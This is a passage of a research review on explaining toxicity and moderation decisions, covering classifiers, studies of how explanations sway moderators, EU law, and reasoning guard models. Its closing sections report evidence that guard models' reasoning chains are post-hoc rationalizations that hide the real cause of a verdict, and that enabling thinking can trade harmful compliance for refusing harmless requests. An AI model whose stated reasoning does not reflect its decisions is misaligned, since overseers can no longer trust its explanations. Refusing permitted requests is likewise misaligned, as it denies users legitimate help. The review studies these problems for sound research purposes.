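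Generating the lists also takes time. SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per prompt on one data-center processor, compared with 0.22 seconds for WildGuard. Running SafetyAnalyst's two Llama models in parallel would halve its time.

For judging prompts, *RealGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 79.9 for Roblox Guard 1.0, a newer model than SafetyAnalyst, and 68.8 for Llama Guard 3. SafetyAnalyst had earlier beaten Llama Guard 3 by about 17 points on average, but on a different collection of prompts, so these figures don't show whether SafetyAnalyst or Roblox Guard is better.

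### An open rule with opaque inputs

In the phishing example, the largest harm is social. It counts for three times as much as individuals' financial loss because the model rated its likelihood as high and that of the financial loss as medium. If the model had rated both as high, the financial loss would count for 0.21 instead of 0.07. The total would rise to 0.09, and the label would be "unsafe" with every weight unchanged. Readers can check the addition, but they can't see why the model chose "medium".

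Crowd workers often doubted these estimates when Li and colleagues asked them to judge entries from SafetyAnalyst's lists. Excluding "unsure" answers, they rated 76.5% of the affected parties plausible, but only 54.4% of the harmful effects and 56.1% of the beneficial ones. Li and colleagues call this broad agreement, which seems generous for the effects. The system can also leave a harm off its list, and then no choice of weights can make that harm count toward the label. For a request to persuade parents to feed infants honey, which is dangerous in the first year of life, it did not list physical harm to the infants.

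The lists are also too long to check in full. For harmful prompts, SafetyAnalyst lists an average of 15 affected parties, with 3.9 harmful actions for each party and 3.6 effects for each action. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 200 harmful effects, and there are about as many benefits by the same calculation. A moderator would see only a selection, such as the top three of each, and the items left out could still determine the label in a close case.

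Training can weaken the explanation in another way. Calabrese and colleagues penalized their model more for wrong slots that led to a wrong intent, which raised F1 on the label from 69.5 to 74.8. But this penalty also rewards a network that detects hatefulness in some other way and then fills in whichever slots produce the matching label. The slots would still determine the label, as the rule requires, but they wouldn't show how the network detected hatefulness. Nobody has shown that the PLEAD model does this, but its output could look the same if it did.

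### Concepts and features inside the model

Concept bottleneck models apply the same design within a classifier, which first computes a set of concepts and then computes the label from those alone. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025), the concepts are adjectives chosen with the help of social scientists. A language model estimates how well each adjective describes a post, and a small classifier computes the label from these estimates. The method reached an average macro-F1 of 0.69 on five datasets of hate speech and counter-speech. Adding a second model's internal representation of the text improved results by 1.8% on average, so the adjectives had left out some useful information. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't make the language model transparent.

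A more ambitious approach takes the concepts from the language model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses this activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained classifiers on such features and reached a macro-F1 above 0.8, better than classifiers trained on the raw activity.

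*Qwen-Scope* (2026) replaces the trained classifier with a rule as simple as PLEAD's. The team counted how often each feature was active in 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts. They kept up to ten features with the largest difference, and labeled a new text toxic if any of these was active anywhere in it. For English, the best F1 was above 0.90 with both Qwen models they tried. Features found in English also worked fairly well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

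Half of the test texts were toxic, so the test overstates the precision such a rule would have where toxic texts are rarer. If precision and recall were both 0.90 on the balanced test, the rule would flag 10% of clean texts. On a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic, only about 32% of the comments it flagged would be toxic.

The *Qwen-Scope* rule can show which feature was active and at which word. This explanation is faithful to the rule, but it doesn't show a moderator or a user what was wrong with the post, because the method selects features by counting and doesn't require anyone to interpret them.

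In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) ran the most detailed recent test of whether such concepts can also be named. They added small modules to several layers of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, and trained it on 1.4 million news comments. The modules turn the network's internal activity into concepts, and the label depends on a weighted sum of these. F1 for toxicity was 0.708, only slightly below the 0.716 of an ordinary ModernBERT classifier.

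To test whether the concepts affected the label, Ranjbar and colleagues switched off those that contributed most to each correct "toxic" label. The model's predicted probability of toxicity fell by an average of 0.347, compared with 0.003 when they switched off the same number at random. The difference is large partly because the ten strongest concepts account for 96% of all concept activity, so a random choice mostly picks inactive concepts. Choosing at random from only the active concepts would make the comparison more demanding.

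The concepts have no names during training. Afterwards, language models proposed names based on the phrases that activated each concept most. An automated audit checked 100 of the names against those phrases and accepted 62 under its strict criteria. One rejected name included "negative moral character", although several of the examples behind it expressed thanks. A moderator who read that name beside a flagged comment would be misled about why it was flagged, even though the concept had affected the label.

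Even a perfect name would explain only the last part of the process. The modules take the activity of an otherwise ordinary network as input, and Ranjbar and colleagues say the modules do not explain the network's earlier computation. The gap between the text and the concepts is smaller than in PLEAD or SafetyAnalyst because the concepts come from inside the classifier, but it remains.

Developers can use the concepts without trusting their names. Ranjbar and colleagues froze the network and trained only a small set of adjustments to the concepts, to make the classifier less sensitive to mentions of groups. AUROC rose from 0.905 to 0.934 for separating harmless comments that mention a group from toxic comments that don't. Replacing one group with another changed the output about half as much as before. However, F1 for toxicity fell from 0.708 to 0.698, and AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.951 for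 separating toxic comments that mention a group from harmless comments that don't.

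## How explanations affect moderators and users

Evaluators can score an explanation against a human rationale or against the model's behavior, but neither score measures how the explanation affects a reader's decision about a post. A good explanation might make moderators faster or more accurate, while a convincing bad one might lead them to accept a wrong label. Users whose posts a platform has removed need a reason they can understand and dispute. Researchers have tested some of these effects on people, and European law now requires platforms to give such users reasons.

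### Arguments for either label

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested whether a language model's explanations could persuade people to accept a label. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied fairness and attribution methods.) They drew 100 tweets from HateXplain, 25 each that none, one, two or all three of the original annotators had called hateful, so half were hateful by majority vote.

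Wang and colleagues then used separate prompts to have GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, explain why a tweet was hateful and why the same tweet was not, regardless of how annotators had labeled it. They also asked for step-by-step versions of both arguments and a neutral account of the tweet's context.

Each tweet appeared in eight versions: alone, with one of the four arguments, with both short arguments, with both step-by-step arguments, or with the context. Three people rated each version from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). With 2,400 respondents, this works out at one tweet per person, so the study compares different people's ratings, not one person's opinions before and after reading the added text. The table shows the average ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the tweets shown alone.

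| What respondents saw with the tweet | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short argument that it is hateful | 3.64* | 3.94 |
| Short argument that it is not | 2.73* | 3.57* |
| Both short arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step argument that it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39* |
| Step-by-step argument that it is not | 2.69* | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step arguments | 3.13 | 4.11 |
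| Context only | 2.82* | 4.05 |

For the non-hateful tweets, the two short arguments produced ratings 0.91 points apart, more than the 0.80 points between hateful and non-hateful tweets when people saw no explanation. Showing both arguments together left the average ratings almost unchanged, and Wang and colleagues recommend this format for moderation.

Respondents also rated how persuasive each explanation was, but these ratings were a poor guide to its effect. Short arguments that a hateful tweet was not hateful scored 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness, yet people who read them rated the tweets 0.39 points less hateful. The step-by-step versions scored higher for persuasiveness, at 2.79, but lowered hatefulness ratings by 0.15. A developer therefore can't show that an explanation is harmless by asking readers whether it convinced them.

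The context explanations were supposed to be neutral, but they lowered the ratings of non-hateful tweets by 0.34 points, so an explanation can influence a decision even when it doesn't recommend one.

### Whether explanations misled people about a fifth of the tweets

Wang and colleagues also claim that the explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but this figure needs more caution than the averages. They counted ratings of 1 or 2 as "non-hateful" and 4 or 5 as "hateful", then compared the majority label of the three people who had read an explanation with that of the three people who had seen the tweet alone. If the two labels differed, they counted the tweet as misclassified.

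An example in the paper shows how a small change in ratings can flip the majority label. The tweet begins "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me". Three people who saw no explanation rated it 2, 2 and 4, so the majority label was "non-hateful". Three others, who saw a short argument that it was hateful, rated it 4, 1 and 4, so the majority label was "hateful". The average rose only from 2.67 to 3, and one person in the second group gave a lower rating than anyone in the first.

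Two groups of three would often disagree even if neither read an explanation. Suppose a share p of all people would call a tweet hateful, and that everyone answers yes or no. The probability that at least two of three randomly chosen people call it hateful is

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

and the probability that two such groups reach different majorities is

2P(1 − P)

The two groups differ only about 1% of the time if p is 0.95, but 38% of the time if p is two thirds. The original annotators had split two to one on half of the tweets in the study. If p were two thirds for those tweets and 0.95 for the rest, the groups would disagree on about 20% of the tweets by chance alone.

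The calculation shows that a figure of 20% is uninformative without a control, a second group rating the tweets with no explanation. It doesn't prove that the explanations misled nobody, because these values of p are assumptions. The results for paired arguments also suggest that chance played a large part. Showing both short arguments didn't change the average ratings, but Wang and colleagues still counted a significant number of misclassified tweets in that version. Either chance caused those misclassifications, or the arguments shifted the ratings of different tweets in opposite directions.

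"Misclassified" is also a strong word for ratings that differ from the judgment of three annotators. Some of the changes may have been corrections, since people who saw no explanation rated the tweets labeled non-hateful 3.16 on average, slightly on the hateful side of the scale.

Long explanations also risked going partly unread. The paired step-by-step arguments averaged 173 words, against 75 for the short pair, and could run past the edge of a phone's screen. Of the 300 people who received them, 69 never scrolled to the end. Wang and colleagues found fewer changed labels when they left these 69 out. They suspect that people who stopped early read only the argument that the tweet was hateful, which came first.

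### Timing professional moderators

The survey's respondents were not moderators and had no platform policy to apply. *Explainability and Hate Speech*, by contrast, timed 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, none of them new hires, as each judged 2,400 posts from PLEAD. Every moderator saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a generic one and 800 with a structured one. The team varied the order of the three conditions and used each block of posts equally often in each.

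The generic explanation described the rule that the post appeared to break. For "immigrants are parasites", it might be a general paragraph about dehumanizing comparisons. The structured explanation highlighted the words that filled each of PLEAD's slots, such as "are parasites" for the dehumanizing comparison.

The team took the highlights from PLEAD's human annotations, because the best available system for producing them had an F1 of only 53. To keep the task realistic, they inserted errors. Of the posts in each condition, 80% were hateful with the original explanation, 10% were hateful with a wrong explanation, and 10% were harmless with an explanation that made them look like violations. In one harmless post, the writer quotes an insult to women and replies "Shut up". The altered explanation still highlighted the insult but no longer marked the reply as a rejection of it.

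| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no clear change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became slower | 7 | 3 |
| Said they used the explanations consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Said they used them only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Said they ignored them | 3 | 2 |

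Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average without explanations, and structured explanations reduced that time by 7.4%. Over eight hours of uninterrupted work, a moderator could judge about 1,710 posts instead of 1,590. Generic explanations saved no time, probably because experienced moderators already know the rules.

Structured explanations may save somewhat more time than measured. All three moderators who became slower with them had seen them first, while still getting used to posts unlike those they normally review. Nine moderators started with structured explanations and eight with each of the other conditions, so this adjustment period slowed the structured condition slightly more.

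Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of explanation, even on harmless posts or on hateful posts with wrong explanations. The professionals made about 2,000 judgments per condition on each of these two groups of posts. If the judgments were independent and about 80% of them were correct, the study could have detected a fall in accuracy of roughly 2.5 percentage points, but it could have missed smaller ones. The labels used to score the professionals were also imperfect, because they came mainly from crowd workers.

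The experiment tested how useful mostly correct explanations are, so it doesn't show how useful a particular classifier's explanations would be. Although only one explanation in five contained errors, some moderators complained about accuracy. They also said they sometimes had to read the whole post anyway to understand the highlighted words in context.

### Why the two results are compatible

Wang and colleagues found that explanations changed people's judgments, while the Snapchat experiment found no change in accuracy. The studies differ in at least three ways that could account for this.

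GPT-3 argued for the label it was given, and for half of the single arguments that label was the opposite of the one most annotators chose. Most of the Snapchat explanations were correct, and they didn't argue for a label. A highlighted phrase is also easy to check against the post, whereas to check GPT-3's claim that the tweet about banning Nazis "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology", the reader has to think of an objection.

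The readers also differed. Survey respondents gave a personal rating of one tweet, often a borderline one, while the moderators applied a policy they knew well to thousands of posts. *Explainability and Hate Speech* also cites research showing that non-professionals often change their minds about a post's toxicity over time without receiving new information.

Finally, the two studies measured different things. A post's average rating can move from 3.2 to 3.6 without changing any moderator's decision to remove it. Neither study tested how professional moderators respond to a fluent but wrong free-text argument, and a platform would need to know this before showing its staff a language model's reasons.

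### Recent tests of reliance on AI advice

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) has since given the idea of showing both sides a stronger test. It studied people who report illegal posts, a task that requires them to choose a legal category and explain their choice. The researchers built an imitation social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and analyzed reports from 450 people in Germany after excluding 39 others. The illegal posts involved hate speech, incitement to crime, banned symbols or drug sales under German criminal law.

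A third of the participants worked unaided. Another third saw one suggested provision of the law, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. Everyone who had AI help received correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on the other, where the researchers had planted an error.

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
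|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was correct | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Showing both sides prevented many errors when the AI was wrong, and may have cost a little accuracy when it was right, though that difference was not statistically significant. Which format is better overall depends on how often the AI errs. If it is wrong about a share e of posts, a user's expected accuracy is

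- with one suggestion: 86.7 × (1 − e) + 46.0 × e
- with arguments for and against: 82.0 × (1 − e) + 74.0 × e

The single suggestion and the arguments for and against do equally well when the AI's error rate, e, is about 14%. At an error rate of 10%, the single suggestion does slightly better (82.6% against 81.2%), but at 30% the arguments for and against do better (79.6% against 74.5%). Classifiers of fine-grained toxicity categories often have error rates above 30%, as the best macro-F1 of 0.56 on the 11 types of sexism suggests.

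Some of the benefit may have come from making people choose for themselves rather than from the arguments, because the single suggestion was highlighted in advance and the balanced version had nothing highlighted. In the error trials, the balanced version even gave the wrong provision stronger support than the alternatives.

Participants were more likely to recover from the AI's mistakes when the suggested provision was irrelevant than when it was closely related to the right one. The balanced format helped most with the closely related suggestions, but it did not improve the reasons participants wrote in their reports or make their decisions less severe. When the AI mistakenly suggested too broad a provision, 92% of participants with the balanced format chose a harsh measure such as removal, compared with 81% of those with a single suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance.

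Experiments on other tasks have had conflicting results on whether a language model's explanation helps people notice its errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve meaningfully. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanation got 72.5% right. The share who recovered from a wrong AI answer rose from 27.5% to 47.5%.

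The LSAT may be a favorable case because each question has one right answer and supplies the facts needed to check an argument. Judging a post's toxicity seems closer to judging the political leaning of a news article. For that task, *The explanation makes sense* (2026) found that GPT-4's explanations made 124 participants more confident and more consistent with each other, but also drew them toward GPT-4's labels where those differed from the reference labels. Greater agreement among moderators could therefore mean that they are all following the same model.

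### What European law requires

*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a paper on Facebook's removal of Arabic posts, summarizes earlier research on how explanations affect users whose posts are removed. Users who learned the reason for a removal were more likely to consider it fair. Explanations also guided their later behavior, and it made no significant difference whether a person or a bot had written them. But a user can consider a removal fair because of a stated reason that played no part in the decision, so these findings support giving plausible reasons but don't establish whether the reasons must be faithful.

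In the European Union, giving a reason is a legal duty. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, applies to services that store content for users. A service that removes a post, makes it less visible, cuts off payments or suspends an account must send the affected user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The duty covers violations of the service's own terms as well as illegal content. It doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, or if the service has no contact details for the user. The statement must include at least:

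- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the territory it covers;
- the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision, including, where relevant, whether it followed a report from someone or the service's own investigation;
- any use of automated means to find the content or take the decision;
- the law or contract term on which the decision rests, with an explanation of why the content violates it;
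- how the user can contest the decision.

The information must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and must reasonably allow the user to contest the decision effectively. Under Article 20, online platforms other than small ones must accept complaints for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not leave those decisions entirely to automated systems.

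A toxicity score alone would clearly fall short, as would a label such as "derogation" with no explanation of why the post fits it. A structured explanation like PLEAD's comes closer because it connects the words of the post to the elements of a rule. Even a generic explanation might be more useful to users than it was to moderators at Snapchat, since users don't know the rules by heart.

### What platforms report

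Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the 131 million statements that 16 large platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. In 99.8% of them, the platform cited its own terms rather than the law.

That percentage says little about toxicity in particular, because Google Shopping submitted over half of the statements, often about matters such as promotional text on product images. The contents of the field for "facts and circumstances" are more informative. Platforms must fill in this field, and can write up to 5,000 characters. Kaushal and colleagues found that most used templates:

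- Google Shopping gave the same general description of its review process in 99.5% of its statements.
- TikTok stated in 98.5% of its statements only that the decision followed its own investigation.
- Facebook and Instagram used two sentences, one for posts and one for accounts. The one for posts was "This content was determined to violate terms of use".

TikTok gave more detail in another field, citing harassment and bullying in about a third of its statements and hateful speech or behavior in 8%. A user would learn which kind of rule was at issue, but not which words or implication broke it. Facebook cited the same section of its terms every time. Kaushal and colleagues doubt that users could write a good appeal from this information, and they leave open whether it satisfies Article 17.

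The statements in the database may contain less information than those that users receive. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database contains neither the moderated posts nor the information about how to appeal. If a notice reproduced the post and highlighted a phrase, the database could therefore omit its most useful part. The figures also come from the database's first months, before smaller platforms had to take part.

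More recent work suggests that vague reporting persists and that the form contributes to it. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, examined the form's 17 categories, from which a platform must choose one for each decision. Three are catch-alls, including "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". A hateful post that breaks a platform's rules fits both that category and "illegal or harmful speech", and the form has no rule for choosing between them. Some subcategories, such as those on age restrictions, appear under both a catch-all and a specific category.

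Ranucci and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to match the categories to the terms of 31 services, but its answers agreed poorly with a human annotator's (F1 of 0.35), so the overlap in the form itself is better evidence. They recommend more mandatory fields and different forms for different kinds of service. They also note that the law sets no benchmark for "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", so each platform decides how much detail is enough.

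### A faithful reason or a stated ground

Article 17 doesn't mention faithfulness, and its requirements can conflict. Suppose the classifier from the beginning of the report, which had learned to flag posts that open with "we shouldn't", removes the sentence about lowering standards to hire more women. In its notice, the platform states that the post violates a rule against demeaning people because of their sex by implying that women are less qualified.

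This notice could satisfy the duty to name a contract term and explain why the post violates it. That explanation only has to relate the post to the rule, so a lawyer could write it without seeing the classifier. The duty to disclose the use of automated means adds little, because a platform can meet it by stating that software detected the post and made the decision.

The difficulty is that the notice must give the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision". If a moderator read the post and removed it because of what it implied, the notice is accurate, whatever caused the classifier to flag it. If the removal was fully automatic, nothing about women's qualifications played any part in the decision. Read literally, the phrase then requires something closer to a faithful reason. But the article sets no test for faithfulness, and the user would have no way to discover the real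 cause.

Under the most likely reading of Article 17, a stated ground with a relevant explanation is usually enough. The article requires enough detail for the user to contest the decision, and an appeal depends on whether the post broke the rule. The user can argue that the sentence was about one hiring plan, and a reviewer can decide the appeal without knowing what part "we shouldn't" played in the decision.

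*Record Sufficiency* (2026) compares Article 17 with a broader rule, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. Article 86 entitles people to be told what part a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions that affect them, and what the main elements of those decisions were. Like Article 17, it does not require an account of what happened inside the model.

To find systematic faults, regulators and auditors need faithful explanations or direct tests of the classifier on altered posts. If a classifier flagged every post with a particular opening but gave users merely plausible reasons, each user would contest a single removal and nobody would learn of the pattern.

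The experiments on reliance also matter for appeals. A reviewer who first reads a persuasive reason for the removal may be less likely to notice that the removal was wrong. Appeals would be safer if reviewers judged the post before seeing the original explanation, or saw that explanation next to the best argument for the user. Sekwenz and colleagues' results make the second option promising, but they tested people reporting posts, not staff deciding appeals.

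### Language models and the Oversight Board

Language models could give users a specific reason for every removal instead of a template. In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced plans to use advanced AI models for content moderation. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the possibility of better explanations for users and fewer wrongful removals. It also warned of bias, invented content, and difficulty with sarcasm and coded language.

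On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened a wider inquiry, which it describes in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The inquiry will produce guidance for all companies that use language models to moderate content, and will draw on the board's early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The board has asked the public how such systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a post to a person, and how companies should test and audit them.

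The board also asks what users should learn about the system, including during appeals. It does not ask directly whether an explanation must reflect how the model reached its decision. Commenters could raise that question when they discuss auditing, and a company that generates a fluent reason for each removal would have to answer it.

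## Guard models that reason before they decide

A language model that explains a moderation decision may write the explanation after deciding. Reasoning guard models instead write a chain of thought before the label, so the reasoning could affect the label. Like other guard models, they screen the prompts and replies of AI systems for harms that include hate speech and harassment. Their developers expect the chain of thought to make labels more accurate and to let people see how the guard reached them.

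### Reasons written for a known label

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guards that reason before they decide, starting from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each guard reads a user's prompt and an AI system's reply, then decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses the request.

Liu and colleagues started with four datasets that had labels but no reasons. They gave GPT-4o each prompt and reply together with the correct labels, and asked it to write the steps leading to those labels. This produced 127,544 examples with three to four steps each.

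GPT-4o therefore had the label before it wrote its reasoning. For the sentence about lowering standards to hire more women, it could justify a toxic label by writing that the speaker assumes women would not meet the present standards, or a harmless label by writing that the speaker objects to one hiring plan and makes no claim about women. The guard has to write its own reasoning chains without seeing the label, but it learns from chains that GPT-4o wrote to fit a given label.

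Training has two stages. In the first, the guard learns to reproduce the chain and then the labels:

loss = −log p(chain, labels | instruction, prompt, reply)

The 8-billion-parameter guard writes an average of 260 tokens per case, compared with 17 for a version that returns only labels, so most of this loss concerns the wording of the reasons.

The second stage concentrates on borderline cases. The guard answers each training example several times, with some randomness. When some answers are right and others wrong, Liu and colleagues pair a right answer with a wrong one, chains included, and train the guard to prefer the right one:

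loss = −α × log σ(A − B)

- A measures how much likelier the right answer has become since this stage began, and B measures the same for the wrong answer;
- σ (sigma) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as A pulls ahead of B;
- α is a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, which is larger for examples that the guard gets wrong more often.

An answer counts as correct if its labels are correct. A reasoning chain with correct labels but poor reasons is still preferred to the chain it is paired with, so this stage does not directly reward good reasons.

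The largest GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 84.1 over the three tasks. WildGuard, the best plain guard in the comparison, averaged 82.0. GPT-4o prompted to reason averaged 78.6, and Llama Guard 3 averaged 63.3.

To show that the explanations are useful, Liu and colleagues gave three annotators a sample of GuardReasoner's apparent errors, along with its labels and explanations, and asked them to label the cases again. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while GPT-4o gained only 3.3 points and Llama Guard 3 gained 0.9.

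The annotators saw only the guard's apparent errors, as in Eilertsen and colleagues' review of HateXplain's labels, so almost any correction would help this guard more than its rivals. They also read the guard's argument before deciding, and a persuasive argument can sway people even when it is wrong. A second group that relabeled the same cases without explanations would have shown how much the explanations contributed. The relabeling tests whether the explanations convince people, not whether they are faithful.

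### A policy supplied at run time

GuardReasoner learns what counts as harmful from its training labels. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, instead take a policy that the developer supplies along with each text, and return a chain of thought and a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from labeled examples.

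Suppose a gaming forum allows insults about how people play but not about who they are. After complaints, it also forbids insulting a teammate who has asked for the insults to stop. To apply the new rule, the forum can add a sentence to the policy it gives gpt-oss-safeguard, whereas a traditional classifier would need new labeled examples and another round of training.

The approach comes from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) says that training put no direct pressure on the wording of gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning chains. The models' training therefore did less than GuardReasoner's to encourage chains that merely look like good justifications.

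OpenAI recommends reading the model's reasoning chains to understand how it reaches its decisions, but warns that they can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied. If a chain cites a rule that the forum never wrote, a moderator can't tell from the chain alone whether the model applied the wrong rule, which would be a real fault, or applied the right rule and described it wrongly.

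In OpenAI's internal test, a model classifies each text under several policies at once, and the text counts as correct only if the model is right under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of texts right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 in thinking mode and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These figures look low because the scoring is strict. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score about 47%.

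OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than guard models that reason, and that reasoning about every post on a platform takes too much time and computing power. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner without making the user wait. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

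A guard can also follow a supplied policy without writing reasons, so the need for an editable policy is not in itself a reason to use a model that writes out its reasoning. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists Mistral's Shieldstral alongside gpt-oss-safeguard among the models trained to follow a supplied policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers gave Shieldstral the full policy of the social network Bluesky and asked about ten kinds of harm separately, and it returned a score for each.

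### The same model with and without a chain

To find out whether the reasoning chain improves accuracy, researchers have to remove it and keep everything else the same. Liu and colleagues compared several versions of their largest guard model, and the table shows the F1 of each version on each task.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter guard | Harmful prompts | Harmful replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
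| Labels only, one dataset (WildGuard's) | 74.3 | 74.7 | 87.7 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 66.1 | 79.8 | 56.6 |
| Chains and labels, first stage | 80.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 |
| Chains and labels, both stages | 81.1 | 81.0 | 90.1 |

Compared with the guard in the second row, the one trained on reasoning chains seems much better at recognizing refusals but hardly better at recognizing harmful replies. This comparison may exaggerate what reasoning adds. The second guard recognized refusals far worse than the first, although its training data included everything the first had seen, which suggests that something went wrong with the labels-only training on four datasets.

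*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by training the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the GuardReasoner training data and changing only whether it had to write a reasoning chain before the labels. Averaged over three runs, F1 was 81.35 with the chain and 81.42 without it. The difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.4.

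| Model | Chain and labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion parameters | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5, 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT, 395 million | – | 82.90 |

Na gives less weight to the T5 result, because that model may have particular trouble producing a label after generating a long text. The ModernBERT model, which Na released as LeanGuard, reads the whole input at once and returns labels without generating text. LeanGuard's lead doesn't show the effect of reasoning alone, because its base model is newer and works differently.

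Liu and colleagues' labels-only guard of the same size had averaged only 72.3 on the same three tasks. (They report 74.7, but their three task scores average 72.3.) Na's labels-only guard scored nine points higher, so much of the benefit that Liu and colleagues attributed to reasoning probably came from a weak baseline.

Na's comparison used one pass through the data, while Liu and colleagues used three passes and then the second stage. A guard that has to learn long chains of reasoning might gain more from extra training. But the released GuardReasoner of this size, which had that training, scored 82.05 in Na's tests, only 0.63 points above the labels-only Llama.

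### Whether the verdict depends on the chain

Removing the chain may have made no difference because the guard decides before it writes one. Na tested this in two ways.

In the first test, the guard generated several new reasoning chains for each input. Na took the majority verdict, which differed from the original on 5.08% of inputs.

In the second test, Na examined the guard's internal activity at an early, a middle and a late point in the chain. Na trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognize harmfulness from the activity just before the verdict, then applied it to the earlier points. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 at both the early point and the end. Na concludes that the verdict is fixed before the guard writes the chain, which then only justifies it.

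The first test is weaker than it seems because Na's conclusion requires comparing the guard's verdicts with and without a chain, and re-sampling only compares verdicts that follow a chain. A guard that reads the same text five times may write five chains that reach the same conclusion, and its verdict may depend on the chain each time. Similarly, a person who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper five times will probably get 408 each time, even if they could not have found the answer without the paper. A more direct test would edit the chain, for example by inserting an argument for the opposite label, and check whether the verdict changes to match.

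The probe result is also open to doubt, because average confidence can stay the same while individual scores change. If confidence rose from 0.1 to 0.9 on 5% of inputs and fell from 0.9 to 0.1 on another 5%, the average would not change, but a tenth of the verdicts would be reversed. The probe also shows only that information about harmfulness is present early on. The guard may not yet have used it to reach a verdict.

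Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found cases where confidence did change during reasoning. They stopped a model's reasoning after each token and recorded the verdict it would give at that point. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. For each model they examined this way, average confidence rose steadily across its false alarms. Some of that rise is expected because they selected texts that ended with the wrong verdict. Still, these models' verdicts were not all fixed before the reasoning began, and in these cases the reasoning made the verdict worse.

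Na later repeated the re-sampling test on GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images as well as text. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), new chains changed 2.5% of the verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images. Longer chains were no more accurate than short ones (the correlation between length and correctness was −0.03). The extra reasoning may have been useless, but we would expect the same result if the guard wrote more about hard cases and the extra reasoning helped with them.

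Doubts about chains of thought predate these guard models. Na cites two papers from 2023 on general-purpose models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues put biasing cues in the prompts, such as solved examples in which the correct option was always A. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the chains short or inserted mistakes, and found that how much the answer depended on the chain varied widely from task to task.

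*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studies four open reasoning models that decide whether to comply with a request, and finds that their thinking is largely post-hoc rationalization. Turning thinking on mostly traded one kind of error for the other, either complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, and did not consistently reduce both in any of the models. One of the four, gpt-oss-20b, is the model from which OpenAI made the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, but the study tested it as a chatbot, not as a guard.

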